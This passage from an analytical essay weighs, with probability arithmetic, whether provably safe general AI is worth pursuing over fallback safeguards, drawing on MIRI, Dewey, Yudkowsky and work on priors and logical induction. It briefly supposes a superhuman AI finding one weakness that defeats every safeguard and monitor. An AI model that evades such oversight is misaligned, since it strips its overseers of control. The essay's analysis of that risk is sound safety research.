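| Half as safe | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Goertzel and Pitt's aim, if someone is sure to achieve it | 100% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Yudkowsky's estimate of such ideas | 40% | About 0 | About 0 |

The chance that the proved system is safe, s, matters as much as the chance of getting a proof. If flaws in the specification or the world model reduce s to 0.5, the threshold for beating Fox and Sotala's fallback doubles to 32 per cent. If Karnofsky is right, s is below 0.1 and the threshold is above 160 per cent, so the proof route does worse than the fallback even if a proof is certain.

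Yudkowsky answered that many people had brought him ideas they thought had a 40 per cent chance of working, and that he knew their real chance was zero. He said that people who are content with a rough chance of success never examine a design closely enough to discover why it fails. He advised them to pick one part of the problem and find a solution they could know was right. This is good advice about how to learn, but his figure of zero rests on his own judgement of the ideas he had seen.

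Fox and Sotala had already questioned such confidence. They said that someone who intuitively puts the chance of disaster at 99 per cent should usually treat it as 70 per cent. If the fallback has a 40 per cent chance of being ready, this correction raises F from 0.4 to 12 per cent. A person who gives the proof route a 5 per cent chance would therefore choose it before the correction and reject it afterwards.

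They also conceded that the fallback might be useless if the first general AI improved itself explosively. Much of the disagreement was about whether there would instead be a slower period in which people could control imperfect systems while others finished the theory.

Several imperfect safeguards together can be better than one. If three safeguards each had an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping a disaster, all three would fail about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). The fallback would then be 78 per cent safe, and the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent. A critic in the thread thought a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeated every safeguard, which would leave the fallback no safer than before. Yudkowsky accepted alarms and human monitoring as ways to discover that a plan had failed, but he thought it suicidal to patch the AI and carry on. Whether safeguards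 fail together also matters for the safety cases that some laboratories now write, which argue that a system is safe enough without proving it.

People can pursue both approaches. If the two succeed or fail independently, and neither takes effort away from the other, the chance of safety is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 per cent. The comparison matters again when the budget is limited, and Fox and Sotala accepted that the institute might do best to concentrate on theory, since hardly anyone else was working on it.

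### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave rough numerical estimates for part of this choice. He assessed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. This research included logical uncertainty and the problem of trusting a successor, so it covered much of the theory that a proof about an AI's reasoning would have relied on.

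Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that MIRI's research, if it matured while people did relatively little other safety work, would significantly help developers build a safe advanced AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent to account for the chance that another approach would make MIRI's research unnecessary. Neither figure is a probability that a safety proof exists or that anyone could find one.

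Dewey had two main reasons for the first figure. First, he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix the behaviour of a real AI system, although AIXI had been available for years. Second, few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. He counted this as evidence against it because he thought social barriers were unlikely to explain their lack of interest. He believed such barriers did explain why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy.

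Dewey instead favoured training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on an argument by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that the AI would not need a perfect grasp of human values. Even a vague understanding of people would be enough for it to learn that they don't want to be killed, and an AI with roughly the right values would ask for guidance and let people correct it. If this works, nobody has to write a complete specification in advance. Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that other research, especially this kind, was more promising than MIRI's, but he called his own arguments loose. He also thought that an AI far above human ability might be much harder to make safe if it had learned its rules of reasoning than if somebody had specified them formally.

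Soares replied that MIRI did not expect that a general AI's code would have to be bug-free or literally proven safe before it was worth running. He defended the research as a way to understand what such a system is doing. So MIRI and Dewey agreed that a full proof was unnecessary but disagreed about how much theory people would need without one.

### Why higher stakes do not rescue a small chance

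High stakes are a reason to work on AI safety, but not a reason to prefer proof to other ways of achieving it. If V is the value of humanity's survival, the proof route is worth p × s × V and the fallback is worth F × V. V cancels when the two are compared, so the threshold stays at F ÷ s however large V is. The fact that humanity's survival is at stake therefore doesn't by itself justify pursuing the proof route on a one-in-a-million chance.

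Yudkowsky refused to argue from tiny chances. He promised to disown any case for MIRI that relied on one, and he had already complained about this style of reasoning on an early mailing list. In *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, he criticised a calculation in which twenty attempts gave a 99 per cent chance of winning. Each attempt needs only about a one-in-five chance if the attempts are independent, but twenty are no better than one if they all succeed or fail for the same reason. He also objected to people who admit to a "1%" chance of success as a substitute for knowing how to solve the problem. Readers later raised his point about linked outcomes against his own figures for self-modification.

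Yudkowsky's principle can leave someone with no acceptable option. Suppose the proof route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and every fallback has a lower chance. Proof is then the best approach, but its chance of success is still too low to justify the effort by his standard. He would have to look for a way to avoid the choice, such as preventing anyone from building the AI.

### From proof to a halt

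In 2013 MIRI said that proofs improve safety without guaranteeing it, although its research put mathematics first and many people thought it was trying to build an AI that was provably good for the world. A MIRI staff member commenting on Fox and Sotala's post also said that "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't possible" and that several layers of technical and social protection would be necessary.

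By 2025, MIRI was saying on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible, and probably not worth pursuing anyway. MIRI said it approves of society taking justified risks. It compared the development of superintelligence to a car heading for a cliff, which people should stop whether or not its seat belts work.

The remark about impossibility concerns behaviour in the physical world, where effects such as Rowhammer can make a system misbehave despite a correct proof. It is therefore no reason to lower an estimate for the narrower proofs about an AI's reasoning that MIRI wanted in 2013. MIRI did change its remedy. It had hoped to work out the theory before others built general AI, and it now wanted them to stop.

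The same arithmetic can support stopping. Suppose the proof route has a 2 per cent chance and the best fallback 5 per cent, but a long halt would raise the fallback to 50 per cent. If the halt has a 70 per cent chance of holding, and the fallback stays at 5 per cent if it doesn't, the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 36.5 per cent. Someone who gives the fallback a 60 per cent chance without a halt would do better to go ahead. Goertzel and Pitt advised developers to hurry, and MIRI asked them to stop. Neither thought a guarantee was possible, but they disagreed about how safe an unproven AI was likely to be.

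## Whether missing evidence leaves the question to the prior

No theorem rules out provably safe general AI, and nobody has built one. People say "there is no evidence either way" in three different situations, and in one of them a person's probability should move away from their prior.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her passport is in her desk. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of the four drawers.

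- Nobody has looked. She has not opened the desk, so she should stay at 50 per cent.
- Somebody has looked and failed. She has searched two drawers and found nothing. Half the places where the passport could have been in the desk are gone, so the probability falls to 33 per cent.
- The evidence cancels. Her husband says the passport is in the desk, her daughter says it isn't, and she finds them equally reliable. She is back at 50 per cent.

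All three descriptions fit provable safety to some extent. No one has tried to prove safety for most possible designs, a few people have tried and failed for others, and the results so far are mixed. How far the prior should move, if at all, depends mostly on how thorough the failed search has been.

A lack of research may itself be weak evidence that a goal is infeasible. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose remarked that some dangers may get little attention because people know that nothing can be done about them. Suppose researchers neglect 90 per cent of infeasible goals and 60 per cent of feasible ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds, which lowers a 50 per cent probability that a neglected goal is feasible to 40 per cent. This inference holds only if researchers considered the goal and decided not to pursue it. Most AI researchers in 2010 had probably never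 considered a safety proof for general AI, so their neglect was very weak evidence about whether one was feasible.

### The effect of a failed search

Let q be the chance that somebody would have succeeded by now if the goal were feasible. If it is feasible, the chance that nobody has succeeded is 1 − q. If it is infeasible, nobody could have succeeded, so that chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is (1 − q) ÷ 1, and therefore

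posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − q)

| Prior | After failure, if q = 0.05 | After failure, if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.818 |

A failed search barely changes anyone's mind if it had little chance of succeeding. Even when q is 0.5, people who started at 0.01 and 0.9 remain far apart. The more optimistic of them would drop to an even chance only if q were about 0.89. So the claim that belief should stay at the prior is strictly false once anyone has searched, but it is a good approximation if q is small.

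Anyone who would be convinced by a proof must become slightly less confident when none appears, so they can't treat failures as irrelevant. Someone with a prior of 0.5 and a q of 0.05 thinks there was a 2.5 per cent chance of a success by now, which would have raised their probability to 1, and a 97.5 per cent chance of a failure. Their probability after a failure has to be 0.487, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by their chances, must equal the prior.

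The value of q is lower for feasibility in principle than for feasibility in practice, because a proof that exists but that people could never find would not have turned up by now. If someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to feasibility in principle and 0.3 to feasibility in practice, and q is 0.05 for feasibility in practice, then q is a third of that for feasibility in principle. The failure to find a proof so far lowers the 0.3 to 0.289 but the 0.9 only to 0.8985.

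If the question is whether a proof of safety will arrive before unproven general AI comes into use, q is the chance that the proof would have appeared by now if it were going to arrive in time. This chance grows as the deadline approaches. Suppose the deadline is twenty years away, and a proof that arrives in time is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. After ten years without a proof, q is 0.5, and a probability of 0.02 that one will arrive in time has fallen to about 0.01. The same ten years might hardly change a person's view of whether people could build provably safe general AI with no deadline.

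People can also easily count the failure twice. Anyone asked today for a gut feeling about provable safety already knows that nobody has achieved it. If they say 10 per cent, that figure probably reflects the failure already, so they should not multiply the odds by 1 − q. The formula applies to the odds they would have given before the search began, if they can say what those were.

### Fossils and other things hard to find

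The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined a slogan popular with scientists, "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". He distinguished whether an observation is evidence about a hypothesis from how strong that evidence is. In his main example, biologists who find a fossil intermediate in form between two living species have some evidence that the species share an ancestor. If they look and find none, is that evidence against a shared ancestor, or just a sign that few animals leave fossils?

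Suppose, to use invented numbers, that if two species share an ancestor, intermediate animals certainly existed, and that if they don't, there is a 50 per cent chance that such animals existed. If the animals existed, biologists have a 1 per cent chance of finding a fossil of one. A find is then twice as probable with a shared ancestor (1 per cent) as without one (0.5 per cent), so it doubles the odds of a shared ancestor. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.995, which lowers the odds by about half of 1 per cent. The missing fossil is therefore evidence against a shared ancestor, contrary to the slogan, but very weak evidence.

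The evidence is even more lopsided for a safety proof. Biologists might find an intermediate fossil even if the species had no common ancestor, but nobody can find a sound safety proof if provably safe general AI is infeasible. Finding one would therefore settle the question, but the probability should barely change if a handful of people try and fail.

Geologists and others who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as important even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that this practice cannot be explained by the view that missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it. He proposes a pragmatic explanation, that appealing to missing evidence gives researchers a framework for investigating the other assumptions that connect the hypothesis to what they expected to see. His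 objection does not affect the formula, in which a failure counts as some evidence whenever q is above zero. But he is right that a failure can be useful without changing the probability much. MIRI's 2013 attempt to design agents that trust their successors failed at the step where Löb's theorem applied, so researchers knew which assumption to change.

### How likely was success by now?

For most of the time that people have talked about provably safe AI, hardly anyone was looking for a proof. The Singularity Institute told GiveWell (2011) that it was still trying to lay "the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the right team were in place. Because the project had not started, its failure to produce a proof is little evidence that the goal is impossible, so q for the years before 2011 must be close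 to zero. The workshops that followed were small, and the participants worked on simplified problems, not on a complete proof for a working system.

A person can get a rough value of q by considering how hard the goal might be if it is feasible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is fairly easy, in which case the people who have tried would have had a 40 per cent chance of success. Otherwise it is hard, and they had a 1 per cent chance. Then

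q = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049

which is close to the 0.05 in the table. (Another way to estimate q is from the years of effort that comparable goals needed.)

With an even prior, this is what the failure does to each possibility:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible and fairly easy | 5% | 3.1% |
| Feasible but hard | 45% | 45.7% |
| Infeasible | 50% | 51.3% |

The probability that provably safe general AI is feasible but hard has gone up. Nearly all of the lost probability came from the idea that it is easy, because if it were, there was a substantial chance that this would have become clear by now. This offers little reassurance to anyone hoping for a proof before general AI arrives, since a hard problem is much less likely to be solved in time. The optimist who told LessWrong that Friendly AI might turn out to be quite easy has more reason to reconsider than someone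 who always expected a long search.

A q of 0.5 implies that this small effort had an even chance of reaching the goal if the goal was feasible, which is implausible. A sceptic could make a stronger case by counting related work, such as the long struggle to formalise morality that Goertzel and Pitt mentioned. If the formal account of morality that a proof might need existed, moral philosophers would have had perhaps a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Their failure therefore multiplies the odds that this kind of proof is feasible by at least 0.7. The factor is closer to 1 the more likely it is that a formal account exists even if the proof is infeasible for some other reason.

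However, most of those philosophers were not trying to write a specification for a machine, and many doubted that morality has a simple formula. Their failure also has little bearing on narrower proofs, such as a proof that an AI keeps its original goals. A q between 0.01 and 0.1 seems reasonable for a complete safety proof, and a somewhat higher one if the specification has to capture human values. With a q of 0.1, the failed search lowers an even prior from 0.5 to about 0.47, and a smaller q lowers it less.

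### When failing to find an alternative is evidence

Physicists sometimes trust a theory that nobody can yet test, partly because years of effort have produced no rival to it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) shows when this is reasonable. It was written with string theory in mind, whose distinctive effects are far beyond what present experiments can detect, but it also gives the Higgs mechanism as an example. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data, so they strongly expected to see signs of the mechanism at the Large Hadron Collider, although they had no special trust in any one version of it.

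Their result works in two steps. Failing to find rivals to a theory makes it more likely that few exist. If few exist, the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. To count as a rival, a theory has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make different predictions about future experiments. Changing the value of one parameter does not produce a new theory.

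Suppose physicists think it equally likely that a theory has no rivals or ten. They give it a 90 per cent chance of being right if it has no rivals and a 20 per cent chance if it has ten, which makes 55 per cent overall. If there are ten rivals, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody has found one yet. Finding none therefore raises the probability that there are no rivals to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent, and the probability that the theory is right to about 64 per cent.

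Dawid and colleagues proved that, under some fairly weak assumptions, failing to find rivals to a theory must raise the probability that it is right. One assumption is that the failure would tell someone who already knew the exact number of rivals nothing more about the theory. Another is that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals. Having more rivals must also never make a failed search or the theory's being right more likely, and in at least some cases it must make both less likely. The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as this isn't certain.

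Yudkowsky's case for proof had a similar form, since it depended largely on his low opinion of the alternatives. But a physical theory that lacks rivals already exists and fits the data, whereas no safety proof for general AI exists, so a failure to find another approach may mean that nothing works.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only proof can make general AI safe, a 40 per cent chance that only some other method can, and a 50 per cent chance that nothing can. Suppose also that researchers would have had an even chance of finding another method by now if one existed, and that they have not found one. Their failure makes proof more likely relative to other methods, because the probability that proof works rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent while the probability that another method works falls from 40 to 25 per cent. But the probability that nothing works rises by much more, from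 50 to 62.5 per cent.

Dawid and colleagues also recognised that scientists may fail to find a rival because the problem is too hard for them. The failure supports both this explanation and the theory, and sometimes it supports this explanation more strongly. They could not say in general which gets more support, because that depends on the probabilities a scientist starts with. The same is true of a failed search for a safety proof, so the table above needs separate rows for a hard goal and an infeasible one.

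Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, observed that the argument assumes the number of rivals is independent of the complexity of the problem, and proved a more general version of the theorem. Independence would be a poor assumption for provable safety, because the problem is probably easier if many designs for a general AI have short safety proofs than if only one does.

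Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept that a theory can gain support without being tested. This objection is weaker against the failed-search formula, because searching a drawer and finding it empty is an ordinary observation, and the formula requires only that the passport might have been there.

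Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only for people who choose implausible priors about the number of rivals. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. This defence is reasonable for particle physics, where theorists have often been right before the experiments. Researchers on provably safe general AI have no comparable record, so the defence does not help anyone draw strong conclusions from their failures, in either direction.

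### How firmly to hold a probability

Evidence that cancels out leaves the probability where it would be with no evidence, but the two cases differ in what John Maynard Keynes called weight, the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability or does not change it.

Two people might both give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The first has already tossed it a thousand times and seen 500 heads. The second knows nothing about it and thinks every possible bias equally likely. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, the first person should move to about 50.5 per cent and the second to about 92 per cent.

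Feasibility is less simple because it is a single fact, not a series of tosses. If two people both start at 0.5 and agree that a new result has a likelihood ratio of 3, both must move to 0.75, however much either has studied. But a newcomer and a specialist should often assign different ratios to the same news. Learning about Löb's theorem may make a newcomer more pessimistic, while a specialist has already taken it into account. The newcomer may then become too optimistic on hearing of a workaround, if the specialist knows of five other obstacles that remain. If a well-informed colleague says 0.2, the newcomer should probably move most of the way there, because the colleague's figure reflects evidence the newcomer has never seen.

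So a bare "0.5" is less useful than an estimate that includes what would change it, such as "0.5, but I would go down to 0.2 if a hundred good researchers worked on this for five years and got nowhere". The speaker is then committed to a q of 0.75 for that future search, which other people can dispute. If a newcomer has no idea what would change their mind, their 0.5 deserves very little trust.

Keynes was unsure how much the weight of evidence should affect practical decisions. The best reason to take it into account is that a person whose estimate rests on little evidence can often improve it easily, by reading or asking. Multifoliaterose similarly recommended that people gather more information about all existential risks before concentrating on one. That is good advice if the information comes easily and soon, but it is worse advice about a proof that has to arrive before a deadline,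 since researchers may need the years spent gathering information to finish the proof.

### Who has to justify a number

In 2010 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu complained that the case for the Singularity Institute was made of estimates that supported one another. *Other Existential Risks* quotes the complaint, in which XiXiDu called the case "a castle in the air" and asked why anyone should believe the underlying data even if the institute supplied them. Some readers were exasperated because they thought XiXiDu had not understood the basics. Others had long wanted the institute to defend its more controversial claims in detail. Multifoliaterose sympathised with both groups.

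The complaint was about the danger from AI and what to do about it, but it applies equally to estimates of whether provable safety is feasible. These also depend on other estimates, such as how hard the specification is and how long researchers have. If a conclusion needs ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

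In the discussion of multifoliaterose's post, one sceptical reader went further and declined to give any probabilities for such things, writing "I have no priors." Another asked whether this made an AI catastrophe exactly as likely as the Earth stopping in its orbit and falling into the Sun. The sceptic said no, because the conservation of energy is extremely well documented, but still refused to give a number. A third reader thought figures such as 4.3 per cent were silly, but that people could at least rank the dangers by plausibility and explain the ranking, as the sceptic had in effect just done.

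The sceptic then faced the harder question of how people should decide whether to act on a danger. They will either act or not, so they make this decision whether or not they admit to having a probability. The sceptic answered that society would use bad reasoning, self-serving lies and inertia, as it always does. This prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't help a donor who wants to do better.

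With Fox and Sotala's figures, working on a proof is better than working on their fallback only if the chance of getting a proof in time is above 16 per cent. A donor who refuses to estimate that chance and gives everything to the fallback acts like someone who puts it below 16 per cent. But the gift does not show whether the donor would put the chance at 15 per cent or one in a million. The donor might also have a different reason, such as trusting the people who run the fallback. Anyone who has to decide must therefore act as if the probability were above or below a threshold, but does not need a precise estimate.

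A rough range is sometimes enough. A donor who thinks the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent can choose the fallback without narrowing the range. If the range is 1 to 40 per cent, it is too wide to settle the choice, and the donor has a reason to fund both projects or to pay for research that would narrow it.

XiXiDu was right that people who ask for money should explain their figures, but that doesn't justify giving a claim zero probability until somebody proves it. Nobody has proved that provably safe general AI is feasible or that it is infeasible. Both claims would therefore get a probability of zero, but their probabilities have to add up to 1.

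## How a prior can be justified without precedents

Failed searches have barely changed the probability that provably safe general AI is feasible, so people's conclusions depend mostly on where they started. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed that starting points also differ in estimates of the danger from AI with the wrong goals. Some people seem to begin near 50 per cent and want evidence for lowering the figure, while others, including him, begin low and want arguments for raising it. He thought it very unclear how anyone should choose a prior for such a question, and even a bit unclear what "prior" means there. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several ways to choose a prior without a record of past cases.

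### Treating the options as equally likely

The oldest method is the principle of indifference, which Leibniz stated in 1678. It means giving every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to think one more likely than another.

If every possibility gets equal probability, the prior on provable safety depends on how a person lists the possibilities. If the options are "feasible" and "not feasible", each gets 1/2. If they are "impossible", "possible but beyond us" and "within reach", each gets 1/3. The probability that provable safety is feasible in practice then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything. Splitting "within reach" into "too late" and "in time" changes the figures again.

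| Options with equal probabilities | In principle | In practice | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible or not, judging each claim separately | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Impossible, beyond us, within reach | 2/3 | 1/3 | At most 1/3 |
| Impossible, beyond us, too late, in time | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Giving even odds to every claim is less modest than it may look, because it leaves no probability for a safety proof that exists but that people find too late. If someone gives a 50% chance that a proof exists and a 50% chance that people will find one before unproven general AI comes into use, they are certain that people will find any existing proof in time.

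The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used an imaginary factory to show that this is a general fault. In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and he asks for the chance that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas up to 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the answer for the same cubes is 1/4. If all volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says the tricky part is explaining what makes two possibilities similar enough to deserve equal probabilities.

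Estimates of how long a safety proof would take have the same problem. Suppose researchers will need between 1 and 100 years, and unproven general AI will arrive in 20. If every number of years in that range is equally likely, the chance of a proof in time is about 19 per cent. But the same range is equivalent to completing between 1 and 100 per cent of the work each year, and researchers need to complete at least 5 per cent a year to finish in time. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is about 96 per cent.

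Henri Poincaré and the physicist E. T. Jaynes thought people could avoid such contradictions by paying closer attention to a problem's symmetries. For example, the probabilities shouldn't depend on whether someone measures time in years or months. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio must then be equally likely, so 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100. The chance of a proof in time is then log 20 ÷ log 100, or about 65 per cent, whether the calculation uses years or speeds. The method also works for the cubes, as long as their edges have a minimum length above zero.

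The method fails, however, for a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half is water is 27 per cent if we apply the method to water's share of the total, but 50 per cent if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. As van Fraassen points out, Jaynes accepted that this problem remained ambiguous, and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to produce a definite prior. The method also needs a range to start from, and nobody knows the right upper limit. If researchers might take up to 10,000 years to find a safety proof, and not just 100, the 65 per cent falls to 33 per cent.

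The principle has had successes. In the eighteenth century, Buffon used it to calculate how often a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines would cross one of them. When the lines are two needle lengths apart, the answer is 1/π, or about 32 per cent, and experimenters have got results very close to this. But the calculation worked because people who drop needles don't aim them. Nobody knows of any similar process that makes half of all unprecedented goals feasible.

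Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. A person who knows nothing should have the same degree of belief in "impossible", in "beyond us", and in "one or the other". The probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the other two, so all three can be equal only if they are zero. But the probabilities of all the options can't all be zero, because they must add up to 1. If Norton is right, a person who has no idea whether provable safety is feasible should say so rather than give it a probability of 1/2.

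### Counting designs

Some people apply the principle of indifference by counting possible AI designs and treating each as equally likely, as Sinick did with his ten billion models.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this to a creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein, because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Creationists quote odds such as one in 10^77. But evolution modifies proteins that already work, rather than drawing them at random from the full set. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so one can fairly easily evolve from the other. AI developers also start from existing data and systems.

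Even if hardly any AI designs have a safety proof, the chance of finding one that does may not be small, because designers can look where proofs are easiest.

The share of safe designs also depends on whether people count programs or distinct AIs. Suppose that of 100 programs, 90 are different ways of writing the same unsafe AI, and the other ten are each a different safe AI. Then 10 per cent of the programs are safe, but 91 per cent of the distinct AIs are (10 of 11). The cube factory has the same problem, because the answer there depends on whether people use lengths or volumes.

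Optimists can misuse counting too, by inferring from the number of possible minds that at least one must be both general and provably safe. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, but none is prime, and likewise no mind can be both general and provably safe if the two properties are incompatible. Gyges quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, among all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, the claim that at least one has some property has "two to the trillionth power chances to be true", which could invite this inference. But Yudkowsky limited a similar remark to logically consistent properties, and whether generality is consistent with provable safety is what is in dispute.

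The best defence of counting is that it shows how much guidance a search needs, and that guidance must have a source. Gyges thinks it comes from studying existing systems and taking fairly small steps from them. This is a good reply if the goal is AI that behaves well, because developers can see how each version behaves and keep the best. It is weaker if the goal is a proof, because a neural network can do better on every test without becoming easier to reason about. Developers who improve it step by step may therefore get no closer to a proof.

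### Dividing the goal into steps

Another method is decomposition, which means dividing a goal into necessary steps, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Provably safe general AI might need five advances:

- a specification that excludes the outcomes people fear
- a design for general AI that people can describe exactly
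- a sufficiently accurate world model
- a way of finding the derivation
- hardware that does what the description says.

If each of the five advances has a probability of 0.5, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If each has a probability of 0.8, it is about 0.33. Few people could explain why 0.5 is a better guess than 0.8 for any of these advances, but the choice changes the result about tenfold. Alternative routes raise the overall chance of success. If three independent routes each have a 0.03 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97³, or about 0.09.

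Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". The blogger jefftk quotes his description of it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). When estimating each step's probability, people forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. They also overlook other routes and prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make a goal look very unlikely. Yudkowsky's examples included the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump might fail in his first campaign for the Republican nomination, which he won.

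Estimating the chance of each advance without taking the earlier ones as achieved can make the combined estimate much too low. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole problem of provable safety is manageable. If it is, each of the five advances has a 90 per cent chance; if it is very hard, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each advance then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying these together gives 3 per cent for all five. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 per cent. It is higher because achieving one advance is strong evidence that the problem is manageable, which raises the chance of the next from 50 to 82 per cent.

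Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's own estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death will live again. jefftk replied that each of his figures had assumed success at the earlier steps, that he knew of only one serious route, and that he had wanted the answer to be higher. He admitted that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes and to adjust one's opinions far enough. He still thought it better to divide a large question than to guess the answer at once, and pointed out that people commonly use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy something. This is a reasonable defence, but a company can check each step against thousands of earlier customers, which nobody can do for the five advances.

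Listing too few steps causes the opposite error. Someone who thinks only of the specification and the derivation, at 0.8 each, gets 0.64, but including the other three steps at 0.8 each would lower this to 0.33. Optimists can also list too many routes. Routes that all depend on the same missing specification may fail together, like the twenty attempts in the calculation that Yudkowsky criticised.

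Decomposition is more useful for showing what an overall estimate implies. A person who gives the whole goal a probability of 0.9 must give each of the five advances about 0.98 on average, and can try to defend that figure. Decomposition can also set an upper limit on the estimate. If every route needs an adequate specification, and the probability that people will write one is 0.1, the probability of the whole goal is at most 0.1.

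### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Whether provably safe AI is feasible in principle is partly a mathematical question. Suppose somebody chooses a specification, a world model, and a maximum length for the program and its proof. Either some program within that length has a proof within that length or none does, and a computer could in theory find out by trying every combination. It would take far too long, but the answer is already fixed. (Whether the world model is accurate is not a mathematical question.)

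Ordinary probability theory is awkward to use here because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Anything provable follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Most people would sensibly give this a probability of 10 per cent, but an ideal Bayesian must give it 0 or 1. An ideal Bayesian would also already know whether a safety proof of a given length exists, so would learn nothing from a failed search for one.

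In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, which requires people to rule out only what they know to be false, not everything that logic excludes. For example, a woman asked whether 8,633 is prime may reasonably give a probability of 20 per cent, since about a fifth of odd numbers of that size are prime. If she then discovers that 8,633 is 89 × 97, she must lower the probability to zero, but her 20 per cent was not a mistake. By this standard, people can give the existence of a safety proof a probability between 0 and 1 and change it when a search fails.

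Hacking's standard doesn't determine which number she should start with. If she has not found any factors, she can start at either 20 or 99 per cent and still meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues made this objection to proposals like Hacking's, and looked for a rule that also applies before anyone has a proof.

"Logical Induction" compares a reasoner's beliefs to prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner will buy or sell the share at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. A slow process proves one theorem after another, and the reasoner can change its prices every day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in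 polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing time doesn't grow too quickly as the days go on.

Suppose the reasoner prices both a statement and its opposite at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and must later pay out exactly $1, for a profit of 20 cents. If the trader could repeat this forever with new statements, the profits would be unlimited, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making such mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues used similar arguments to prove that logical inductors learn many patterns long before they can check them. For example, they learn to give about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, describes logical inductors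 as outpacing the process that proves the theorems.

These results concern a reasoner's long-run behaviour and do not provide a starting probability for a single claim. The rule allows a trader to make a limited profit from one absurd price. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. So a person can give the existence of a safety proof a probability of 0.001 or 0.999 today without breaking the rule.

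"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm that produces a definite number for every statement each day, but its early numbers depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it considers the possible traders. The paper describes the algorithm as impractical, but it shows that a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics in an orderly way. It also supports a useful test. If a person makes many mathematical guesses at 10 per cent and half of them turn out to be true, other people can profit by betting against that person, even though no single guess was clearly wrong.

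### Using a range

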